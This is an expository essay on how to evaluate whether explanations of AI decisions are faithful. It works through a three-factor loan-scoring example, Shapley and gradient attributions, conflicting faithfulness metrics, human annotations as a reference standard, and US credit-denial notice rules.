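# Faithfulness of explanations of AI decisions when the reference standard is uncertain

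## What it takes to explain a model's decision

An explanation of an AI decision is a statement, in numbers, words or a diagram, of why a model gave a particular output. It is faithful if it accurately describes what made the model produce that output, whether or not people find it convincing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who is looking for the misleading feature behind an error. An unfaithful explanation would mislead either of them. But usually nobody knows the true cause of the output independently of the explanation, so there is no certain standard to check the explanation against.

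Consumer lending is one field where the law requires explanations to be accurate. A US lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on this rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The lender does not have to say how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so a notice may just read "length of residence". The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable methods for picking the reasons and allows any other method that produces substantially similar results.

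### A denial with no single cause

A predictive model computes a score from an input, such as an applicant's record, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, describes how this works in lending. A model estimates the probability that the applicant will default, and the bank declines the loan if the estimate is above a threshold it chose beforehand. Real models use many features, but three are enough to show most of the difficulties of explaining a decision.

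Suppose a lender denies a loan if the score exceeds 0.5. The score is 0.6 if either of two credit bureaus (companies that keep records of people's borrowing) reports a missed payment, and a second report adds nothing to the first. Call the two reports A and B. High card balances, C, add 0.4. With each factor equal to 1 or 0,

score = 0.6 × (A or B) + 0.4 × C.

One applicant has all three factors. The score is 1.0 and the lender denies the loan.

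Removing one factor at a time does not show why the applicant was refused the loan. Without A, the other bureau's report still adds 0.6, so the score stays at 1.0. The same happens without B. Without C, the score falls to 0.6, which is still too high. Removing A and B together, however, would have lowered the score to 0.4 and got the applicant the loan. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the output. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same structure in credit scoring, where a penalty may apply if either of two factors is adverse. Replacing the factors one at a time then attributes the penalty to neither.

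The whole model fits on one line, so anyone can read it and work out its output for all eight possible applicants. The difficulty in explaining its decisions comes from asking which single factor made the difference when no single factor did.

### Four forms of explanation

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For this denial, it might give 0.3 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.4 to C. A rationale lists a subset of the input as the reasons, without numbers. An example is "missed payment at the first bureau, missed payment at the second". The notice a US lender sends is a rationale in this sense. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, people commonly derive rationales from attributions by keeping the features with the highest numbers.

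If a language model handled the applications, the lender could also ask it to explain its decision. The reply would be a self-explanation, the model's own account of its answer, such as "the applicant has missed payments on file, and the high card balances add to the risk". A related kind of text is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers.

A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces the behaviour. In a neural network that had learned to compute the loan score, the circuit might consist of a unit that switches on when either bureau reports a missed payment, a second unit that tracks card balances, and the connections from both to the output.

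These forms differ in what they can express. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares several of them on a fact-checking task, in which a model checks a claim about the Rodney King riots and the most populous county in the USA against a passage of evidence. An explanation that highlights single words might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but it can't show that the phrase about the most populous county corresponds to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. A sentence can state that link, though even a well-written sentence doesn't prove that the model used it. The attribution for the loan has the same limitation as word highlighting, because a reader cannot tell from 0.3 and 0.3 that A and B are substitutes for each other.

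### Where the numbers come from

The attributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 are the factors' Shapley values. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a model, the features replace the players and the score replaces the gains. A feature's Shapley value is the amount the score moves when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one by one, starting from none.

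This requires deciding what the score is when a feature is absent. Here, an absent feature is set to zero, meaning that the bureau reports no missed payment or the balances are not high. Three features can be added in six orders.

| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
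| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Whichever bureau report comes first collects the whole 0.6, and each comes first in half of the orders. The three averages add up to the full score of 1.0. For a model with $n$ features, the general formula for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$.

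Nair and colleagues propose this calculation for denial notices, with an approved applicant's values in place of the zeros. However, it divides up the score rather than the decision. In the loan model, C has the largest attribution but never changes the outcome for anybody, because the score is at most 0.4 without a missed payment and at least 0.6 with one. If the same average is applied to the decision, counting a denial as 1 and an approval as 0, A and B get 0.5 each and C gets 0. A lender that put only the factor with the largest score attribution in its notice would cite high card balances to someone who could pay off every card and still be denied.

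Several well-known methods produce attributions for models too large to work out by hand. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which computes or approximates Shapley values but treats an absent feature as unknown, using the model's average output given the features that are present. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes with a tiny change in each feature, and often multiply that slope by the feature's value.

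The methods need not agree, even on the loan. A gradient requires a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1, such as 0.6 × (A + B − A×B) + 0.4 × C, which gives the right score for all eight applicants. For the applicant with all three factors, the slope in A is zero because B is already 1, and the slope in B is zero because A is already 1. A plain gradient method therefore returns 0, 0 and 0.4. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) objected to gradients because they are zero wherever the output has levelled off. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. With a baseline of all zeros, it gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. LIME can give either answer, depending on its weighting. If all eight combinations of factors count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum has coefficients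 of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, but as the weighting narrows to copies of the applicant that differ in a single factor, the coefficients for A and B shrink towards zero.

It is not clear that any one of these answers is the right one. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties that most people would want, including that the numbers add up to the model's output. But the proof assumes a definition of "absent". Sundararajan and colleagues compared their own method, integrated gradients, with the Shapley value on a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input at 1, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They conceded that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed such methods in *Local Additive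 Feature Attribution* and concluded that none is free of assumptions. On that view, the numbers 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 mean little without an account of how the calculation treated absence.

### What to check an explanation against

The term "reference standard" comes from medicine, where researchers have long had to evaluate new tests without knowing for certain who is ill. *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reports on diagnostic tests (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a reference that makes no errors. Such references are rare, and for some diseases only an autopsy could confirm the diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* lists ordinary sources of error in reference tests, including inexperienced readers of scans, limited image resolution and tissue samples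 that miss the disease. When the reference is wrong, a study can count a new test's correct diagnosis as false, as *Addressing the need for economic modelling* describes.

The best available check on an explanation may be the effect of deleting a feature, or a list of reasons that a person wrote down. Neither is the ground truth, which is the true cause of the model's decision. Medicine has a similar problem, but explanations are harder to check in one respect. A patient either has pneumonia or does not, whichever test the doctor orders, whereas it is far from clear that every model output has a single cause.

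This uncertainty has four sources: the question is not fixed, the cause cannot be observed, inputs are missing, and several causes could explain the decision. They often occur together but are worth distinguishing, because learning more about the model helps with only some of them.

An open question such as why the lender denied the loan means why it denied the loan rather than approving it, so answering it requires an approved applicant for comparison. Nair and colleagues discuss several candidates, including a profile with typical values and the approved profile closest to the rejected one. The choice of comparison can change the answer. If the comparison is someone with none of the three factors, A and B get 0.3 each and C, high card balances, gets 0.4. If it is someone who also has high card balances but no missed payments (a score of 0.4, so approved), A and B still get 0.3 each, but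 C gets zero because the two people do not differ in it. Both sets of numbers add up exactly to the difference in score. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that an exact sum shows that the numbers account for the chosen comparison, but not that the comparison was the right one.

The cause of a large neural network's decision cannot be observed directly. The network contains too many numbers to take in at once, and its owner can read every one without learning which of them amount to a reason. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs of faithfulness, and Sun points out that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would separate an attribution method's errors from the model's errors or from the side effects of altering the data. Ribeiro and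 colleagues thought an explanation often could not be completely faithful unless it fully described the model, so they asked only that it be accurate for inputs close to the one being explained.

Missing inputs cause trouble both in making decisions, because real records have gaps, and in testing explanations. Suppose an applicant has high balances and a clean report from the first bureau, but the second bureau has no file. If the lender fills the gap with a zero, the score is 0.4 and the loan is approved; if it fills the gap with a one, the score is 1.0. If the lender denied the loan, it could not cite the gap, because the CFPB does not accept missing information as the reason when the lender had enough data to decide. It would presumably have to name a factor whose value nobody had observed. To test whether a feature mattered, the tester has to remove it, but Lundberg and Lee note that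 most models cannot run with arbitrary inputs missing, so the tester has to put something in its place.

Several causes may also fit the evidence equally well. "A missed payment at the first bureau" is enough to produce the denial, and so is "a missed payment at the second", so a test of sufficiency alone will pass both. The same ambiguity can arise inside the model. Sundararajan and colleagues note that training can produce different internal settings that compute exactly the same function. For example, one network might check the first bureau's report and use the second only if the first is clean, while another does the reverse. In each case, the denial depends only on the report that the network checks first. Both networks give all eight applicants the same scores, so nobody could tell from the outputs which one the lender was using.

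## Accurate about the model, accurate about the world, or merely convincing

Suppose the lender's notice reads "missed payment on file". An applicant might ask whether the missed payment raised the model's score, whether people who miss payments default more often, or just whether the reason sounds sensible. These questions can have different answers. If the model had relied on the applicant's postcode instead, the notice would be false about the model, even though missed payments do predict default and almost anyone would accept them as a reason.

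Faithfulness measures only how accurately an explanation describes the way the model reached its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes a definition by Oana-Maria Camburu that also distinguishes it from giving the correct argument for the task. If a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, a faithful explanation describes that reasoning.

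A system can easily produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations people wrote and then used to explain another model's decisions. It learns to write what people would write, and nothing guarantees that its text matches what the model did. In the worst case they describe, a judge reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

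### Five guidelines and a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg offer five guidelines for testing faithfulness. Researchers should state which property they are measuring. They should not ask people to judge the quality of explanations or rely on gold labels, the answers that people have marked as correct. They should test supposedly self-explanatory models as strictly as any others. For example, many researchers had assumed that a network's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each word, showed the reasons for its output, until later work cast doubt on this. Finally, researchers should not infer faithfulness from how well people perform a task when given explanations.

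Jacovi and Goldberg defend the last guideline with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Helping people is much of the purpose of an explanation, but these highlights would help without showing how the model works.

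They also reject the idea that an explanation is either faithful or not. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information, and the two will diverge on some input. A researcher who looks for a counterexample will therefore nearly always find one. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. A method might be good enough for classifying film reviews but useless for question answering.

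### Whether people can recognise a faithful explanation

The ban on human judgement and gold labels rests on a short argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People need explanations of a model because they do not understand how it reaches its outputs.
2. Someone who does not understand this cannot tell whether an explanation of it is accurate.
3. For the same reason, nobody can supply the correct explanation as a gold label. Annotators can only record what they think the model should have relied on.
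4. Therefore, human ratings and gold labels measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

We can fairly assume that people don't understand large neural networks, but some models are simple enough to understand. For example, anyone who has read the one-line loan formula can see that an explanation citing the applicant's age is false.

Judging an explanation may not require understanding the model, because checking a claim is often easier than coming up with it. Someone who could not have worked out why a network denied a loan can still change the applicant's card balances and run the network again to test the claim that the balances made the difference. However, the evidence then comes from the run, not from the person's opinion. People who only read the explanation are more likely to need an understanding of the model to judge it.

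In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's written reasoning affected a later one. They had two language models write out their reasoning on simple maths problems, then deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model rewrite a later one, with random variation switched off. Eighty university graduates each answered 50 questions by picking, from four earlier sentences, the one whose deletion had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

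One of the study's examples suggests some caution. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and an earlier one mentions the 60 metres, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The problem also gives the distance, so the model could still have copied it from there after the obvious sentence was deleted. This may be overdetermination again, as with the two credit bureaus. The study shows that people are bad at predicting the effects of single deletions, but they could still be right about what the model drew on.

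Researchers can build a model or dataset in which they know the cause because they planted it, so the claim that nobody can supply correct explanations is too strong as a general rule. It fits ordinary annotation well, though, because annotators usually never see the model. They mark the evidence for the correct answer, which does little to explain why a model gave a wrong one.

### Human annotations as a reference standard

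Researchers use human annotations anyway, partly because they are available. They may also check only whether explanations look plausible, as five of the 14 studies reviewed in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* did.

For text, annotators typically highlight the words that justify a label. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined two hate speech datasets annotated this way. The English one has about 20,000 social media posts, each with three annotators, who labelled the post as normal, offensive or hate speech and marked the relevant words. Their agreement was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The overlap between annotators' highlights, measured as the words they shared divided by all the words they marked, was 0.35 in the English dataset and 0.67 in the Portuguese one,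 which had two expert annotators. In one English post, two annotators saw hate speech and marked "illegal", while the third found the post only offensive and marked "idiot".

How much annotators agree on highlights depends on the task. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 for the sentiment of film reviews, where words like "terrible" stand out, and 0.64 for grammar. But its annotators were checking highlights that a language model had proposed, which probably raised agreement. In *LiTEx* (2025), two people marked the words that supported a written explanation they had both read. Their highlights overlapped by 0.889 with each other, but by 0.659 and 0.712 with the dataset's original highlights.

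Muscato and colleagues preserve the disagreement by giving each word a graded weight instead of taking a majority vote. This gives a better record of what people think, but it still doesn't show what the model did. They also asked five people to rate the faithfulness of highlights on forty posts, partly by guessing whether the prediction would change without the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against this kind of judgement, and running the model without those words would have shown whether the prediction changed.

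For medical images, specialists outline the relevant area. In *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, Pe, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked four radiologists, two of them still in training, to mark the fractures on 27 X-rays of the spine. Surgeons had already confirmed that the fractures existed, but the radiologists' agreement on where the fractures were was 0.025, barely above chance. The radiologists could not adjust brightness or contrast as they normally would, which may explain some of the disagreement. Specialists' marks can be much more consistent. In *Computer-aided detection of equivocal spinal tuberculosis on X-ray*, marks made from X-rays alone overlapped by 0.75 on average with marks based on CT scans, across 40 cases.

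Pe and colleagues merged the radiologists' four outlines into one and compared it with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model's output. Maps computed directly from their fracture classifier overlapped the outline by 7.30%, while maps from separate networks trained to imitate them overlapped it by 8.34%. With 27 images, the difference may be noise. But if the merged outline were the test of faithfulness, the imitations would count as more faithful to the classifier than the maps they copied.

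The problem is clearest when a model is right for a bad reason. *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes image classifiers that recognised horses by a source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifiers no longer recognised the horse when the tag was removed, and they classified a picture of a car as a horse when the tag was pasted onto it. A faithful explanation would highlight the tag, but an annotator would outline the animal. The faithful explanation would therefore have no overlap with the reference, while a false one that highlighted the horse would get a perfect score.

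Low agreement with human annotations can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong about the model or that the model uses reasons people would not have chosen, and the comparison alone does not show which. An online guide from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes that such comparisons rest on the assumption that a model that predicts accurately does so for the intended reasons. That assumption did not hold for the horse classifiers.

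Comparisons with human annotations measure plausibility, which can be useful. If other evidence has already shown that explanations are faithful, checking them for mismatches with the annotations is a good way to find a model that relies on something it should not. A more plausible explanation can also be less faithful. Sun found that explanations built from phrases matched human annotations better than single-word highlights did, but that deleting those phrases affected the model less than deleting the single words.

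### True to the model or true to the data

An explanation can also be about the world without relying on anyone's opinion, by following the statistical patterns in the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of the Shapley value. One credits only features that the model uses, while the other shares the credit with features that correlate with them. For a model that predicted death within five years, the second version credited body mass index, which was not one of the model's inputs.

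"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the right choice of explanation method depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model, whereas a biologist cares about the genes and would accept a different model. In a test on real loan data, resetting each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average lowered the model's estimate of default risk much more when the ranking came from the method that is true to the model. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, the method that is true to the data found more of the 40.

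A harder case is a feature that the model does use but that carries no information by itself. Suppose a model has to predict $z$ from two measurements:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $d$ is a disturbance unrelated to $z$. The best predictor is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$ exactly. If $z$ and $d$ are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, there are four equally likely cases.

| z | d | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
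|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

$z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of $x_2$, so $x_2$ alone doesn't help predict it. With $x_1$ alone, a model would have to guess whenever $x_1$ is 1, and would be right 75% of the time overall. With both features, it would always be right. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor, because it helps remove noise from another feature.

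Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that crediting $x_2$ misleads people. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model may use age to correct for that variation. A doctor who learns that age was important to the prediction may conclude that age is a risk factor, or may distrust a model that is working well. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from another feature. They therefore propose that, for purposes like checking models or scientific discovery, a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target.

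Many popular methods fail this requirement. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived formulas for the output of common methods on a simple two-feature problem of this kind. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values among those that credit the suppressor. Even Shapley values that are true to the data do so. When $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, learning either value alone leaves the expected output at 0.5, and learning the other raises it to 1. The feature learned second is credited with the increase of 0.5, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25. Deleting features doesn't reveal the problem, because the model does get worse without $x_2$.

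The obvious reply is that the model does use $x_2$, because $x_2$ is in the formula and changing it while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output. An explanation that left it out would be false about the model. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, but they question what "using a feature" means in such cases. If the disturbance changes, $x_1$ and $x_2$ move together and the output stays the same.

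Their requirement can also deny credit to features that are informative only in combination. If the target is whether two fair coins match, neither coin alone is associated with the target, so neither could receive credit, although together they determine it completely. *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise argues that scoring each feature separately against the target is not enough.

Crediting $x_2$ is therefore faithful to the model. The error comes when a reader takes "the model used this" to mean "this predicts the outcome". Haufe and colleagues are right that people often want to draw that conclusion and that a faithful attribution does not justify it. An explanation such as "the model subtracts $x_2$ to remove the disturbance from $x_1$" would be equally faithful and much harder to misread.

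### Known, inferred and unknown references

If human annotations don't measure faithfulness, testing it requires another reference standard. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) divides the possibilities into known, inferred and unknown ground truths.

The ground truth is known when the model is simple enough to read. In a linear model, a feature's attribution should match its value multiplied by its weight. For $x_1 - x_2$, the weights are 1 and −1, so an attribution that ignored $x_2$ would be wrong. But a readable formula does not always determine the attributions, as shown by the disagreement over how to divide the loan score between the two bureaus.

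Sometimes researchers can infer the ground truth from a model's success. Leiter and colleagues describe a network that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural from the words before it. It was right more than 99% of the time, so the researchers inferred that it was using the subject of the sentence, and expected a good explanation to give the subject the highest score. This is reasonable if no other cue could have produced such accuracy, but there may be one, as there was for the horse classifiers.

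For most large models, the ground truth is unknown, so researchers check whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. For example, they remove the words with the highest scores and measure how far the model's confidence drops. Leiter and colleagues note that this test uses a looser definition of faithfulness.

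## Choosing what an explanation must be accurate about

Before testing whether a model behaves as an explanation implies, a researcher has to decide what the explanation implies. Suppose the lender's notice gives a single reason, "missed payment at the first bureau". It could mean that this report was enough by itself to get the loan denied, which is true. It could also mean that the score would have been lower without the report, which is false, because the second bureau reported a missed payment too. Both are claims about the model that anyone can check against the formula, so asking for an explanation that accurately reflects the model does not settle which one to check.

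### Three measures and a reversal

Shanklin and colleagues use three published measures of faithfulness to illustrate the problem. Each measure compares the model's score on the original input, $s(x)$, with its score on altered inputs. A higher score must mean stronger support for the output being explained. For the denied loan, $s$ can be the lender's score.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two of the measures in 2020. Both apply to a rationale $R$:

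$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $x^{R}$ is the input with only the features in $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input with those features removed. Low sufficiency is good because it means the score stays up when only the selected features are kept, and high comprehensiveness is good because it means the score falls when they are removed.

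Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies to an attribution $\phi$:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The tester draws a change $I$ at random from a distribution they have chosen and subtracts it from the input. Multiplying each feature's change by its attribution and adding the results gives $\phi^\top I$, the fall in the score that the attribution predicts. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted fall and the actual one, so lower is better.

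The applicant with all three factors has a score of 1.0. Removing a factor again means setting it to zero.

| Rationale | Score with only these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the notice has room for one reason, A is the more faithful choice by sufficiency and C by comprehensiveness. If it has room for two, the more faithful pair is A and C by sufficiency, and A and B by comprehensiveness. There is no measurement error, since the formula is known and the arithmetic is exact.

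The result also depends on what $s$ stands for. If $s$ is the decision, with 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval, removing either A or C alone doesn't change $s$, so the two tie on comprehensiveness. Keeping only A still leads to a denial, but keeping only C leads to an approval, so A scores better on sufficiency and the reversal between A and C disappears.

Infidelity can rank the same two attributions differently depending on which factors the tester removes. For this applicant, the Shapley value gave attributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the plain gradient gave 0, 0 and 0.4. If the tester removes one factor at a time, the falls are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the gradient has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley value has 0.06. If the tester draws equally from all seven ways of removing one or more factors, the gradient does worse, with 0.103 against 0.051, because it misses the large fall when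 A and B are removed together.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four yes-or-no features whose score never falls when a feature is added, so the disagreement does not depend on the model behaving strangely. The score with all four features is 20, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two features with the highest attributions.

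| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is the best on a different measure, so an auditor who had to approve one would in effect choose it by choosing the measure.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

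Shanklin and colleagues break such measures down into three choices, which together make up what they call a specification. The tester chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They write this as

$$\text{Faith}_\Sigma(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

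where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ is the distribution from which the tester draws each comparison $\omega$, $\ell$ is the rule for assessing the model's response, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the rule for combining the assessments. $\Sigma$ stands for all three choices. They rewrote eight published measures in this form, flipping the sign where necessary so that higher is always better.

| Measure | Change to the input | Response that counts in favour | Combination |
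|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes from a chosen distribution | The score falls by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features, all of one size | The score falls more for sets with higher total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the rationale | The score falls | Single comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Disturb the top-ranked features, adding more at each step | The score falls | Mean |
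| Prediction gap on important features | Disturb the top-ranked features | The score moves in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | The score stays high | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Restore the top-ranked parts of a blurred image, adding more at each step | The score is high | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Disturb all but the top-ranked features | The score stays put | Mean |

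Small differences in these choices can change whether an explanation appears faithful. Suppose the loan formula also subtracted 0.2 for a long career with one employer, and an explanation of the denial ranked that feature first. Removing the feature would raise the score by 0.2. The explanation would do worse on comprehensiveness because the score moved in the wrong direction, but better on the prediction gap, which measures only the size of the change.

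Faithfulness correlation and infidelity can disagree even when they use the same comparisons. With one factor removed at a time, the Shapley attributions and the gradient's attributions both correlate perfectly with the actual falls of 0, 0 and 0.4, but so would attributions of 0, 0 and 0.1. Correlation measures whether the attributions rise and fall with the effects, whereas infidelity also measures whether they are the right size.

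A specification counts as a rewriting of a measure only if it ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original measure does. Among other conditions, Shanklin and colleagues also require that the tester choose the comparisons without looking at the model's responses, and that the assessment use the model's scores on only the original input and the altered one. The restriction on scores limits what their account can establish.

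### One incomplete requirement or several rival ones

Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons why researchers might disagree about faithfulness. They might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness. They might share one idea but fill in its details differently for different uses. Or they might agree on exactly what to measure and differ only because their measurements contain errors.

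Shanklin and colleagues think the disagreement is mostly about details. Under all eight measures, an explanation is faithful if a claim it makes about the model's behaviour is correct. The measures differ in what that claim is, which alternative inputs it covers, and how strictly it must hold. The researchers argue that these differences are to be expected, because accuracy always belongs to a particular claim, and neither a rationale nor an attribution makes its claim explicit. A list of features could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. An attribution could be a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking, or just a way of picking the top few features. On this view, faithfulness is a single requirement that is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is for.

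Jacovi and Goldberg had taken a similar position in 2021, when they called the requirement "vague and incomplete". They proposed completing it by asking whether the explanation is true to the chain of causes that people read into it. The right measure then depends partly on the audience. If applicants take a listed reason to be something they could fix, a list of reasons that were only sufficient for the decision will mislead them.

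Someone who believes in one correct definition could reply that the eight measures are all imperfect signs of it. Shanklin and colleagues answer that their specifications reproduce each measure exactly, so the measures define different quantities rather than computing one quantity with different errors. This answer is not quite enough, because a blood test and an X-ray also measure different quantities, and both can be imperfect signs of the same disease. The loan model provides a stronger reply. Everyone can see how it works, but that doesn't tell them whether A or C is the more faithful single reason. A defender of one correct definition would have to say what further fact decides it. No disagreement remains once someone spells out the claim, as in "A alone is enough for a score of 0.6".

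The idea that faithfulness is a contested concept is harder to dismiss. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that one person might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, while another might be content if removing the features lowers the score. They find no such dispute among the eight measures, but their conditions admit only measures based on scores. The two networks discussed earlier give every applicant the same score, though one checks the first bureau's report before the second and the other does the reverse. Every measure in the table gives "missed payment at the first bureau" the same result for both networks. Someone who cares about the internal computation would call that explanation faithful to one network and not the other, and no choice of comparisons would change their mind. Shanklin and colleagues claim their conclusion only within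 their scope, where it seems right.

A more pessimistic response is to give up on faithfulness as a goal. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues for the view that faithfulness may not be "a sensible design goal" for graph neural networks, which take networks of linked items as input. In the loan example, a notice that listed all three factors would get the best possible scores, a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1.0, but it would be worthless because it would only repeat the applicant's record. This is a reason to limit the length of explanations and to ask what they are for, but not to stop caring whether they are true. Azzolin and colleagues themselves recommend setting a measure's parameters according to the task.

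The account covers attributions and rationales for single outputs, tested by changing the input to a fixed model. It does not cover circuits, self-explanations, or tests that alter the model, such as retraining it on data with some features removed. A self-explanation can state its claim directly, as in "the loan would have been approved without the missed payments", so choosing what to test may be easier, even if testing it is not. The choice of comparisons raises a separate problem, because removing features from an input can make it unlike the training data, and the model may then behave oddly.

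### What a US denial notice must be accurate about

Shanklin and colleagues propose filling in the missing details by looking at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purposes. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they deny credit, as required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, if a lender used a scoring system, the reasons it gives "must relate only to those factors actually scored in the system". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, and it must give the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The notice must therefore be accurate about the model rather than the data. A lender whose model relied heavily on a suppressor would apparently have to list it, even if it puzzled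 the applicant.

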